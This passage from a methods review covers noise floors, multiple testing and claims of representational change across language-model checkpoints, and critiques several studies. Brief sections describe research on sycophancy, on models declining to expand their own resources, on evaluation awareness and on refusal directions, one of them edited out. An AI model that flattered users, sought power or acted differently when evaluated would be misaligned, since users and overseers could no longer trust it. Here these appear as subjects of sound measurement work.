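The chance of reporting any unchanged layer as changed is then at most 5%. Because every layer gets the same shuffle, the maxima reflect the correlation between layers. With normal noise of known size, a layer's change must exceed 1.96 standard deviations to count if only one layer is tested, and 3.16 if 32 independent layers are tested. The threshold for correlated layers is between the two. The smallest possible p-value is 0.008 however many layers there are, so five fits per checkpoint are enough to reach the 5% level.

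Standardising in step 3 gives each layer its own floor. Without it, nearly all the maxima would come from the noisiest layers. With 16 independent layers like A and 16 like B, the unstandardised threshold would be about 0.059 at every layer, which is 30 standard deviations at A. But the standardised values don't measure the size of a change. With five fits per checkpoint they cannot exceed 5.9, however large the change, so researchers should also report the excess change.

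The guarantee can fail if the same data determine what to test. *GLOW* (2026) applies the procedure to regions of three-dimensional images that it builds from the data, and in its simulations, strong effects violated the condition the guarantee requires. To avoid this problem when comparing checkpoints, the layers or groups of layers have to be chosen before looking at the changes.

Shuffling text labels instead of checkpoint labels tests whether the best layer's probe beats chance. Vicidomini's 200 shuffled searches over 29 layers, described earlier, work this way. The probe must be refitted after every shuffle, and Braun shows how to reduce the computation with ridge regression. Its predictions are linear in the labels, so one calculation per layer and data split can be reused for every shuffle, and 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Resampling the items while keeping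 the fitted probe is a poor substitute because it gave false positive rates of up to 8.7% in Braun's simulations, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% for shuffling and refitting.

Holm's method needs only the p-values. It compares the smallest of 32 with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like the maximum statistic, it limits the chance of any false alarm, but it doesn't use the correlation.

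False-discovery control is less strict and aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported layers below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest rank $i$ at which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05i/32$, and reports all the layers up to that rank. It is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, which tests on different layers plausibly have.

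Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.0017, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. One layer passes Holm's method and four pass Benjamini–Hochberg. If the layers are correlated enough to behave like ten independent ones, the maximum statistic has a per-layer cut-off of about 0.005, and three layers pass. With only five fits per checkpoint, no layer's own p-value can be below 0.008. No layer can then pass Holm's method, and Benjamini–Hochberg needs at least six layers at that minimum.

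Grouping the tests makes the correction less severe. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a study of protein representations, sorted 57 planned tests into four families and applied Holm's method within each. In a family of 22, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0023, compared with 0.0009 if all 57 tests were in one family, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the four families can reach 20%. The study fixed its families before inspecting the results for networks of different depths, so those results could not influence the grouping.

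*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) tests clusters of a network's units from the top down, and tests the parts of a cluster only if the whole cluster passes. A similar design for checkpoints could test all the layers together, then the early, middle and late thirds, then individual layers. This suits changes spread over many neighbouring layers, because the group test can detect them even if no single layer stands out.

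### The dispute over the best-matching layers

The maximum statistic is central to the disagreement between Gröger and colleagues and Shi and colleagues about whether vision and language models converge. It scores each pair of models by the highest CKA between any layer of one and any layer of the other. Gröger and colleagues argue that deeper models get higher maxima partly because there are more layer pairs to search. They demonstrated this with random activations in simulated models of 2 to 128 layers. Scores still rose with depth when they calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum. The rise disappeared when they repeatedly shuffled the inputs, using the same shuffle at every layer, and calibrated the real maximum against the maxima from the shuffled data.

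Shi and colleagues object that this gives all the layer pairs one threshold even though their chance levels differ. Chance-level CKA grows with effective dimension, so the threshold ends up near the largest chance level of any pair, and a different pair may have the highest real score. In BLOOMZ, the largest chance levels were mostly in the first two layers, but the real maxima mostly came from other layers. Across the five BLOOMZ models and three other language models, 112 of 136 real maxima were in the last tenth of the model. From the smallest model to the largest, the average maximum rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold from 0.135 to 0.184, so the gap stayed at 0.20. The threshold for the pairs with the highest real scores stayed between 0.107 and 0.121, so the rise in early layers' chance levels had cancelled out the rise in late layers' scores.

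Shi and colleagues then repeated the analysis on three more families. The table gives the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Uncalibrated maximum | Calibrated maximum | Each pair calibrated before taking the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
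| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Calibrating each pair first restored the trend for BLOOMZ but not for LLaMA-1 or OpenLLaMA, so a threshold from the wrong layers is not the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction. In LLaMA-1, the largest chance levels and the real maxima were both in late layers, and the threshold rose by 0.033 while the score rose by only 0.014. This fits Gröger and colleagues' view that much of the raw trend reflects growing chance similarity. But LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each, so no trend within either family could be statistically significant.

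Debiased CKA should help settle the question because its chance level is zero at every layer. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration lowered its correlation with model capability from 0.65 to −0.01, and unequal chance levels cannot explain that drop. Shi and colleagues found almost no effect on their own models (0.37 before calibration and 0.36 after) but do not explain the discrepancy.

They also dispute that the number of layer pairs matters much in real models. In their main comparison, the maximum over layer pairs, averaged across shuffles, was only 0.00006 above the highest average for a single pair. Gröger and colleagues simulated independent layers, and searching many pairs inflates the maximum more when layers are independent.

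The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether any two layers are more similar than chance. It is less reliable for comparing how similar different models are, because it can subtract one layer's chance level from another layer's score. The same mismatch could occur between checkpoints if a researcher compares the largest raw change with the largest raw difference between refits. Standardising each layer before calibrating the maximum addresses both objections, although it wouldn't necessarily restore the trend in LLaMA-1.

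### Which floor for which claim

A claim about one layer chosen in advance needs that layer's own noise floor and no correction for multiple tests. With fewer than about ten refits, it makes sense to shrink the layer's estimated variance towards the value pooled across layers. A raw pooled floor is suitable only if the refits show no sign that noise differs between layers. A claim that one layer changed more than another needs a floor for the difference between their changes, because noise common to both layers partly cancels in that difference.

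Claiming that at least one layer changed, or identifying which layers did, requires a separate floor for each layer, followed by the maximum statistic across layers. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for listing layers to investigate further. Naming the most changed layer takes more evidence, since a significant change at layer 12 doesn't show that layer 13 changed less. The bootstrap over fits can measure how often layer 12 has the largest change. The size of its change should come from new refits, because the largest measured change is probably inflated by chance.

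For a claim about the whole model, the researcher first combines the layers' results into one score, such as the average standardised change, and then measures how much that score varies between refits. Combining the per-layer floors as if they were independent makes the result look far too precise. If the noise in any two of 32 layers had a correlation of 0.65, averaging the layers would reduce the standard deviation by only 19%, whereas the formula for independent layers gives 82%.

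## Claims about a whole training run

A series of checkpoints lets researchers ask how fast a representation changed during training and when, if ever, it settled. The answers depend on which checkpoints they compare, because checkpoints 50,000 steps apart usually differ more than checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Equal gaps can be hard to find, since some series have closely spaced checkpoints early in training and widely spaced ones later.

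### Why dividing by the number of steps misleads

It is tempting to correct for unequal gaps by dividing each measured change by the number of steps. Let $f$ be the noise floor and $g(D)$ the real change over $D$ steps. The resulting rate is

$$\frac{\text{measured change}}{D} = \frac{f}{D} + \frac{g(D)}{D}.$$

The floor doesn't grow with the gap, so $f/D$ is largest for the shortest gaps. Suppose a model never changes and the floor is 0.16. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart give a rate of 0.16 per 1,000 steps, and checkpoints 25,000 steps apart give 0.0064. If the gaps widen from 1,000 to 25,000 steps during training, the model seems to slow down 25-fold.

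O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) argue in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* that the same arithmetic has misled biologists studying why evolution seems to run faster over short periods than over long ones. They shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in five published datasets, recalculated the rates and got almost the same pattern. In the largest dataset, the fitted curve explained 86.9% of the variation in the real data and an average of 85.6% in the shuffled data. Researchers can run the same check on a training run by shuffling the measured changes among pairs of checkpoints while keeping each pair's gap fixed. If the curve of rates barely changes, it mostly reflects dividing each change by its gap.

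Real change is rarely proportional to the gap between checkpoints, so subtracting the floor doesn't solve the problem. In Wilam's study of a code model, the set of neurons that respond to a Python construct changed by 19% beyond the floor over 1,000 steps and by 40% over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, both starting around 84 billion tokens into training. Dividing by the number of steps gives 19% and about 1.6% per 1,000 steps, a twelvefold difference at the same stage of training.

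One reason is that training steps partly cancel each other. If every step were independent, as in a random walk, the squared distance travelled would grow in proportion to $D$ and the distance itself in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$. For a concept direction, $1 - \cos$ would then grow in proportion to $D$ while it is small, and the angle in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$. Dividing the same movement by the number of steps would therefore give a constant rate for $1 - \cos$ and a falling rate for the angle. The change in an overlap score is also capped, because a set can't lose more than all its members.

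Dividing by $\sqrt{D}$ isn't a general remedy, because real training is not a simple random walk. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) resumed training already trained image networks and found that the squared distance from the starting weights grew as a power of the number of steps. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) found that the power changes during training, with the weights moving away faster than a random walk at first and more slowly than one later. Wilam compared one layer's weights with a random walk whose step size equals the learning rate. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 0.65 times as far as the random walk early in training and 0.30 times as far late.

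It is therefore safer to compare rates only between pairs of checkpoints with about the same gap, after subtracting the floor from each pair.

### Which neurons respond to Python constructs

Wilam's *Representational drift in a code model* is a detailed example of this approach. It follows 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the built-in function "len", through 35 pretraining checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B. The checkpoints run from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens, with a constant learning rate. The first twenty are 1,000 steps apart. After that, each was trained on about 1.25 times as many tokens as the one before, so the gaps grow from 5,000 to 91,000 steps.

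For each construct, Wilam generated 720 prompts that use it and 720 that contain the same word in another role, such as inside a comment. A neuron's response to the construct is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by the ordinary spread of its activations. The construct's carriers are the 5% of neurons with the largest responses, or 7,373 out of 147,456.

The noise floor comes from the twin prompt sets described earlier, which keep each construct's eight cores (the basic code structures) but redraw the names and surrounding code. At a trained checkpoint, the twins' carrier sets have a median overlap of 0.84, and Wilam subtracts the remaining 0.16 from the turnover between checkpoints. The median overlap in an untrained model is 0.28.

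| Gap in steps | Turnover beyond the floor, first reading | Turnover beyond the floor, last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 (4 billion tokens) | 0.19 (84 billion tokens) |
| 20,000–30,000 | 0.40 (84 billion tokens) | 0.30 (near the end) |
| 50,000–100,000 | 0.53 (84 billion tokens) | 0.35 (near the end) |

Turnover slowed at every gap but didn't stop. Near the end of training, the change over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about twice the floor. The full list of responses also kept changing, so the cut at 5% doesn't explain the continued turnover. In 92.5% of the departures from a carrier set, the neuron's response fell by more than the difference between twins.

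About 57% of the neurons that left a set later returned to it, after a median absence of 10,000 steps. By comparison, 17% of similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time later entered it. Comparing two widely spaced checkpoints therefore can't distinguish a neuron that left for good from one that was briefly absent, and counts of the births and deaths of SAE features may have the same problem.

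Behaviour settled much earlier than the carriers did. Wilam could track the model's prediction loss for 16 constructs where the grammar largely determines what comes next at certain positions. After the first 4% of training, the loss was flat in 20 of 24 series. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) more than removing random neurons did. Removing the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens raised it by only 0.14 nats more than random removal, with a 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.42. The model had therefore learned these constructs early but kept changing which neurons it relied on for them, so the date when it "learned" a construct depends on whether the researcher measures behaviour or carriers.

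### Four errors that created false results

Wilam had predicted that most carrier sets would settle, and wrote down a rule for determining when they did before looking at the data. The rule compared each checkpoint with a later one trained on 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens. A construct counted as settled once the share of carriers kept between the two rose above 0.70 and stayed there.

By this rule, twelve constructs settled at 1.527 trillion tokens. But the training run ends soon afterwards, so they could be compared only with nearby checkpoints, which always share more carriers. One construct there kept 0.611 of its carriers when compared with a checkpoint at 1.56 times as many tokens and 0.717 with one at 1.25 times as many, so the choice of partner alone moved it across the threshold. A version of the rule with partners a fixed number of steps away produced 13 false dates for a similar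 reason. Wilam now requires the two versions to agree and at least two later checkpoints to confirm the date.

All 169 constructs falsely appeared to settle at the first checkpoint of the annealing branch, a short continuation of training with a falling learning rate. This happened because the branch covers so few tokens that nearly all its checkpoints share more than 70% of their carriers. A settling date now counts only if an earlier checkpoint in the same series was below the threshold.

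Another error affected the dates for the size of the response, which Wilam estimated separately. The analysis had measured size in units of each neuron's ordinary spread, so the dates partly reflected that spread shrinking. Constructs ten times as common seemed to stop changing 1.9 times as early in these units, but only 1.2 times as early in raw units.

The last error was dividing turnover by the number of steps between checkpoints. An early draft did this for widely spaced checkpoints and concluded that change per 1,000 steps was "roughly constant". Wilam then fitted a curve that allowed for the gap but forced turnover to be zero at a gap of zero. Since twins at one checkpoint already differ by 0.16, the curve fitted the short gaps poorly and levelled off where the data did not. Measuring turnover at fixed gaps showed that change kept slowing.

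### What the twins leave out

The twins share their cores, so the 0.16 leaves out noise from the choice of cores. This doesn't undermine the finding that the carrier sets changed, because every checkpoint processed the same prompts and an unchanged model would have produced exactly the same set each time. For the same reason, subtracting the full 0.16 probably understates the change on these prompts.

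The shared cores matter more for claims about a construct in general, because another eight kinds of "for" loop might have different carriers, with faster or slower turnover. Even changing how often each kind of surrounding code appears moved the response profile 2.34 times as far as redrawing the prompts did. Wilam estimates the effect of the cores by resampling the eight, but eight is a small sample. Drawing the second twin with new cores would include this variation in the noise floor directly.

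With only one training run, the twins also can't show whether another run would have settled. The constant learning rate is another limit, because it keeps updates large until the end. Turnover slowed for all 169 constructs on the annealing branch, but the training data changed when the learning rate did, so either change could be the cause.

### Testing whether a null result means anything

A finding that nothing settled is informative only if the method would have detected settling. Wilam tested this by adding artificial settlings to the measured turnover series, along with noise from other constructs' series. Each settling was abrupt or gradual and began at one of five points between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Wilam then applied the corrected rule to 338 of these altered series for each combination of starting point and shape.

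| Artificial settling | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Abrupt, at any of the five dates | 99.1–99.4% |
| Gradual, up to 500 billion tokens | 99.4–100% |
| Gradual, at 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens | 0% |
| None added | 0% |

Finding 0 settled constructs out of 169 is therefore good evidence against abrupt settling by 1.5 trillion tokens and against gradual settling that began by about 500 billion. It is not evidence either way about gradual settling that began later, because that settling would still have been under way when the record ended. The detected dates were never earlier than the true ones, so any date from this rule is an upper bound on the true date.

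Wilam corrected the rule after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion. The injection test eases that concern by showing that the stricter rule can still find settling. But one version of the rule labels 159 of the 169 constructs "censored", Wilam's term for cases where a crossing would come too late to confirm. The fixed-gap turnover of 0.30 is better evidence that the sets were still changing near the end, because it doesn't depend on the rule.

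The opposite claim, that something is unstable, needs a test of whether the method can recognise stability. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories to see when models give in to a user's opinion. For each checkpoint, they mapped which of 240 moral questions the model was most likely to give in on. They measured how much one checkpoint's map helped predict another's, beyond what its answers without pressure predicted. On a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction), the median between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints of the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 models was only 0.01 to 0.13.

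A low value could mean that the map changed or that each map was mostly noise. Huang and Cai tested whether each map from the final models in their comparison of training routes reappeared when the two answer options were swapped, and all the models passed. Pretraining checkpoints need to pass the same test before a low value can count as evidence of change. The K2-Horizon models provide a partial control. Neighbouring checkpoints from their later pretraining scored 0.60 and 0.43, so the method can detect a persistent map. Any difference in checkpoint spacing between the series would also affect this comparison.

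### Stating how large a change could be hidden

Researchers can report the largest change the data allow instead of reporting "no change". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this for behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varied the share that was harmful, and measured how often the model declined chances to expand its own resources or access. The test had 30 questions, each worded six ways.

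Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from each unchanged model. Across 40 models and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

The minimum detectable change depends on the test's design. A test with a 5% significance level detects a change at least 80% of the time only if the change is at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Paraphrases don't count as separate questions, because their answers are correlated.

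An equivalence bound is a property of the result. It is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For an estimated change $x$ with standard error $\sigma$, the range is plus or minus

$$|x| + 1.645\,\sigma.$$

If the excess change between two checkpoints is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, the upper bound is 0.043. The researcher can report that any change beyond the floor was probably smaller than 0.043, which is more useful than reporting that it was not significant. The estimate must be allowed to be negative, because rounding negative values up to zero would bias it.

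When Kaplan made three-quarters of the training answers harmful, the model's rate of aligned answers was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice alone, with a bound of 3 points either way. Kaplan notes that this bound leaves out differences between servers, which also reached about 3 points. For some other comparisons, the data could not rule out a 5-point change, so those results mean only that the test detected no change.

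Even a tight bound covers only what the researcher measured. The model in this example reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often than the model trained on correct advice. Similarly, a tight bound on accuracy gives little information about whether the probe's direction moved.

### Jitter between checkpoints as a substitute for retraining

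Bounds and injection tests on one training run can't show what another run would have done. Kaplan also measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's activations along directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Resampling the test prompts changed these measurements by 1% to 3% of the full effect, but repeating the fine-tuning with another seed changed some of them by about 20%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likewise found that benchmark results varied roughly twice as much between training runs as the usual sampling error suggests.

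Jitter, the scatter among the last checkpoints of one run, is a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. *Signal and Noise* tested it on benchmark scores by training ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten more with different data orders. Across benchmarks, jitter explained 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% in noise from data order.

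These figures show that benchmarks with a lot of jitter also tend to vary a lot between training runs. They don't show that the two kinds of noise are the same size. The study averaged each run's last checkpoints before comparing runs, so its measure of seed noise excludes most of the jitter. A comparison of single checkpoints from different runs includes both:

$$\sigma_{\text{single}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{jitter}}^2.$$

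If seed noise and checkpoint jitter each have a standard deviation of 1 point, a single checkpoint's score has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. Averaging five checkpoints with independent jitter from the same run lowers it only to 1.10, because averaging doesn't reduce the seed noise.

Jitter between checkpoints can be larger than the effect under study. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model learns better grammar if it is first trained on an artificial language. For one 500-million-parameter model, the gain on a grammar benchmark was 2.93 points at step 10,000, but the average over six checkpoints was −0.28, and only two of the six showed a gain.

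Estimating jitter takes more checkpoints than researchers often use. In *Signal and Noise*, an estimate from five checkpoints was within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value less than half the time for most benchmarks. An estimate from 20 checkpoints was that close more than 90% of the time for most benchmarks, but this overstates its accuracy because the 20 checkpoints were among the same 30. If scores were independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 checkpoints would be within 20% of the true value about 78% of the time.

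The evidence from benchmarks probably applies best to results that are a single score, such as a probe's accuracy. It doesn't apply to which neurons or features carry a concept. Two checkpoints of one run share most of their history, so many of the same neurons or features can carry the concept in both. A neuron in one run has no particular counterpart at the same position in another run, so jitter between checkpoints would greatly understate the difference between runs.

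Even for a single score, a steady trend inflates the scatter among the last checkpoints. Fitting a straight line to the scores and measuring the scatter around it removes most of that trend. Neighbouring checkpoints can also share errors, which makes the scatter too small. So it helps to check whether more widely spaced checkpoints scatter more around the line.

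## Checking a published claim of change

A paper's methods section and appendices usually contain enough detail to check its comparison without rerunning anything. It helps to ask these questions in order:

1. What did the researchers compare? If it was a model before and after fine-tuning, check that the first model is really the parent of the second.
2. What did they refit? A new artifact at each checkpoint adds refit noise, and a frozen one doesn't.
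3. Which null did they use? Refits at one checkpoint test for change. Random directions, shuffled labels and random weights only test whether there is anything to find.
4. Which layers did they use, and did they choose them before seeing the results?
5. Which data did they use? Check whether both checkpoints processed the same inputs, and whether the floor uses the same kind and amount of data as the comparison.
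6. How many repeats did they run? Count separate fits, not pairs, prompts or features.
7. Is the claim about change or sameness? Change has to exceed the floor. Sameness needs a test that could have detected a change.

A claim with no suitable noise floor is unsupported, but it may still be right. A reader can judge whether it is likely to be wrong by estimating a plausible floor from similar artifacts and checking whether noise of that size could produce the whole result.

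### Births and deaths of features in Pythia

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed SAE features through the training of two Pythia models. They report that features appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times as fast in the first 1% of training as afterwards. They also identify about 50 long-lived features, called carriers, and believe the model organises its other features around them.

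| Question | Answer for this study |
|---|---|
| What did they compare? | Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 |
| What did they refit? | A separate TopK SAE at every checkpoint and layer |
| Which null? | Shuffled activations and random feature pairs, but no matching of two SAEs from one checkpoint |
| Which layers? | Four per model, spread evenly through its depth |
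| Which data? | Held-out text, with the same 20,000 tokens for all the matching |
| How many repeats? | Three extra seeds for the smaller model and two for the larger |
| Change or sameness? | Both: rapid early turnover and a lasting set of carriers |

The paper paired features from consecutive checkpoints one-to-one and accepted a pair if the two features' activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. An unpaired feature counts as born if it comes from the later checkpoint and dead if it comes from the earlier one. A feature that the later checkpoint's SAE fails to learn therefore counts as dead, even if the model still uses it.

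The missing floor is the number of births and deaths that two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would show. It could be large. Peng and colleagues retrained SAEs with new seeds and found matches for 91.8% of features at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and only 54.5% at 32,768. The SAEs for Pythia-160M are wider still, with 49,152 features. They also had very little training, on at most 256,000 activation vectors, or about five per feature. Li used nearly 800 times as many for a narrower SAE and found that the match rate between seeds rises with training. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average similarity of 0.376 between two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70M, on a scale where an SAE compared with itself scores 1.

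None of these figures gives the floor directly, because the models, scores and thresholds differ. Stecher and colleagues also count only features active on at least 100 of the 20,000 tokens, which leaves 2,408 of almost 200,000 features in the final Pythia-160M. Common features tend to be more repeatable, so the floor may be lower than these comparisons suggest.

#### The early burst

The factor of 40 compares rates per training step, so it has the problem described in the previous section. One comparison covers the first 1,000 steps, and five cover the remaining 142,000. If every comparison showed the same number of births, the rate would still be 28 times as high in the first 1,000 steps.

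The counts did fall, however. Stecher and colleagues count births by the number of tokens on which the new features are active. In the smaller model, the count fell from 1.29 million in the first comparison to 154,000 in the second and an average of 23,000 in the last four. A constant floor can't produce that decline, but a changing one could produce some of it, because the first comparison starts from a model with random weights, and SAEs trained on such a model may be less repeatable than those trained on later checkpoints.

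Representations very likely did change fastest at the start, as Wilam found in a code model after subtracting a noise floor, but the factor of 40 is unsupported. A better estimate would compare equal gaps, such as steps 1,000 to 2,000 and steps 142,000 to 143,000, with two SAEs at each checkpoint.

#### Which features survive

Among the features present at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the most broadly active quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the most narrowly active quarter. Refit noise alone could produce this difference, because a feature has to match in five comparisons in a row to survive. If the model never changed, and each new SAE recovered a broad feature with probability 0.845 and a narrow one with probability 0.36, the survival rates would be $0.845^5 = 43\%$ and $0.36^5 = 0.6\%$.

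Those probabilities are plausible for SAEs this wide and this briefly trained, so the study can't show whether narrow features are short-lived in the model or just hard for SAEs to find consistently.

#### What the extra seeds support

The number of carriers varied by at most 12% across seeds. With every seed, at least 70% of the carriers were already broad at step 1,000. These results support the claim that the procedure reliably finds about 50 carriers, most of which appear early.

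A stable count doesn't show that the same features become carriers each time. If each of the 3,198 features at step 1,000 had an independent 1.6% chance of becoming a carrier, the expected count would be 51 with a standard deviation of 7, or 14% of the count, even though which features became carriers would be random.

The count is even weaker evidence about feature births and deaths, because two SAEs could each yield 51 carriers while most of their other features failed to match. The paper doesn't specify whether the "independent initialisations" are new SAEs on the same Pythia models or new training runs of Pythia. If they are new SAEs, the missing noise floor can be computed without more training, since the four SAEs at each checkpoint of the smaller model already give six pairs per layer.

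Li found that the match rate between two SAEs with the same starting weights falls as training continues, because they begin as copies. The paper being checked doesn't say whether the SAEs at different checkpoints shared a seed. If they did, their short training could have left many features close to where they started, which would make some features look persistent. About a third of the carriers were already weakly active in the untrained model. That may be a real effect of random weights, but a shared seed could also contribute.

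#### Are carriers important because they persist?

Removing all 51 carriers from the smaller model raised its prediction loss by 0.90 nats (95% interval 0.51 to 1.26), compared with 0.57 nats (0.27 to 0.90) for removing 49 similar features that had persisted less. The two intervals overlap. The gap is clear in the larger model, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats.

This measurement uses only the final checkpoint, so it doesn't need a floor for turnover. But Stecher and colleagues attribute the gap to the carriers' persistence through training, and a feature counts as persistent in this study only if successive SAEs also recover it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that reappear across seeds matter more to a model's predictions, even at a single checkpoint. The carriers may therefore be important because they are repeatable. A researcher could separate the two explanations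 by removing equally repeatable features that appeared late in training.

The claim that a carrier's activity settles before its direction has a similar weakness. The matching favours this result because it selects features whose activity stays similar and puts no condition on their directions. Replacing the carriers' final decoder directions with their step-1,000 directions raised the loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than removing the carriers. The missing control is the same replacement with directions from a second SAE trained on the final checkpoint. If that also raised the loss by about 0.96 nats, the increase would reflect the difference between dictionaries, not later training.

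#### A change visible without an SAE

The best-supported change is in layer 11 of the smaller model. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active SAE features fell from 612 to 39. Over the same steps, the average length of the raw activations rose from 62 to 99, though it fell in the other three layers. Their largest single activation fell from 108 to 15, and their effective dimension fell from 84 to 28. These three measurements don't use an SAE, so refit noise can't explain the changes in them. Training the final checkpoint's SAE on ten times as much data left 38 active features instead of 37.

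At the final checkpoint, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction was worse than replacing them with their average. The dictionary no longer described the layer well, so the model didn't necessarily lose hundreds of concepts.

### Evaluation awareness in Olmo

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* claims that a direction stays the same between the post-trained stages (cosines of at least 0.998) but changes from the base stage (cosines of 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model). The direction at each stage is a difference in means over the same 16 pairs of prompts, which mention either a real user or an AI evaluator.

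The paper reports random-direction nulls for classification and for the link between probe scores and the model's outputs, but not for the cosines. It doesn't refit the directions, and only the test prompts vary across its ten seeds.

Sixteen pairs is a small sample. By Varshney's formula, a direction estimated from 16 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions has $v = 512/\rho^2$. If the classes were as well separated as Varshney's harmful and harmless prompts, $v$ would be between 0.14 and 0.47. Two independent fits to an unchanged model would have a cosine of 0.72 if $v$ were 0.39, which is within that range.

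But these fits share their prompts. If their errors have correlation $q$, the expected cosine for an unchanged direction can't fall below $q$, however large the noise, so noise alone could produce 0.72 only if $q$ were below 0.72. Pairing the prompts also removes some of the noise, so the direction probably moved, though we don't know how far. Some of the difference could also come from formatting, because the paper uses each model's own chat template for its prompts.

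The sameness claim is more secure. Even with $v = 0.47$ and perfectly shared errors, a measured cosine of 0.998 implies a true cosine of 0.997. A few coordinates with very large values could still hide a change in the others, so the claim also needs a scaled cosine. The split-half comparison described earlier would provide a noise floor for the change from the base model without new prompts.

### Refusal directions across fine-tunes

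Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared the refusal directions of 20 published models with those of the official instruction-tuned versions. Among eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. They conclude that drift varies widely within a model family.

The geometry panel gives one cosine per model, at one middle layer, and no cosine between refits. A plausible noise floor wouldn't account for the wide range of cosines, because difference-in-means directions for harmful requests usually have refit cosines well above 0.9. One model's fine-tuning altered only layers 48 to 63, so its activations at layer 28 were unchanged and its cosine there is 1.00, as it should be. This confirms that the calculation adds no noise, but doesn't measure how much the direction would change if it were refit on new prompts.

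The choice of parent is a bigger problem. The three models with the lowest cosines (0.18, 0.40 and 0.41) all have weights that differ from the instruction-tuned model's by 18.3% at the measured layer, while the other five differ by at most 3.8%. One of the three is the original Llama-3.2-1B from before instruction tuning. The identical distances suggest that the other two were fine-tuned from that original model, so their low cosines may mostly reflect the instruction-tuned model's training rather than their own. Comparing these two with the original model would show how far their fine-tuning moved the direction.

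Han and Takahashi also found that changing the layer or the way they pooled tokens could shift the cosine by about 0.5 for several models, so the exact values mean little without those settings. Behaviour can also change while the direction stays the same. One model scored 1.00 even though its creator had edited its weights to remove refusal. Han and Takahashi found only a weak association between the cosine and performance, and they advise against using the cosine to decide whether to deploy a model.

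### A probe before and after reinforcement learning

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a published version trained by reinforcement learning on school maths problems. In each model, Nabi fitted directions separating 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions. Averaged across 28 layers, the cosine between the two models' directions was 0.453 for mean differences and 0.445 for logistic-regression probes. Both models' probes still classified the examples almost perfectly.

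There is no refit floor. Within the base model, the mean-difference direction and the probe have an average cosine of 0.85, but that compares two methods on the same examples, so it doesn't measure sampling noise. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the mean-difference result. For that, refits on separate data would need to have a cosine of only 0.453, and refits on shared data an even lower one, but Alpman and Altun found 0.78 to 0.97 for this kind of direction. The probe result is weaker evidence because logistic-regression refits can disagree far more.

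The activations themselves also differ. For the same input, their average cosine similarity was 0.987 at the first layer and 0.489 at the last. Computing it involves no fitting, so an unchanged model run through the same code would have a similarity of 1.

The claim that reinforcement learning caused the difference remains unsupported. The catalogue page *Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think* (2025) lists the parent as Qwen3-0.6B, which is the name of Qwen's post-trained model; the pretrained model is Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Nabi calls the starting model "base" but doesn't make clear which weights that means. If it means the pretrained weights, the comparison also includes all of Qwen's post-training.

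Nabi also ran the starting model through a custom implementation, and the paper doesn't report checking that its activations match those from standard code. A small discrepancy could grow from layer to layer and resemble the reported drift. Running the starting model's weights through the code used for each model would test this. If the two match, the cosine between their activations should be 1 at every layer.

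Even with the right parent, the result might not be specific to reasoning. Nabi notes that the study has no null for directions unrelated to the task, so it can't distinguish a rotation of this direction from a change affecting all directions.

### A minimal reporting template

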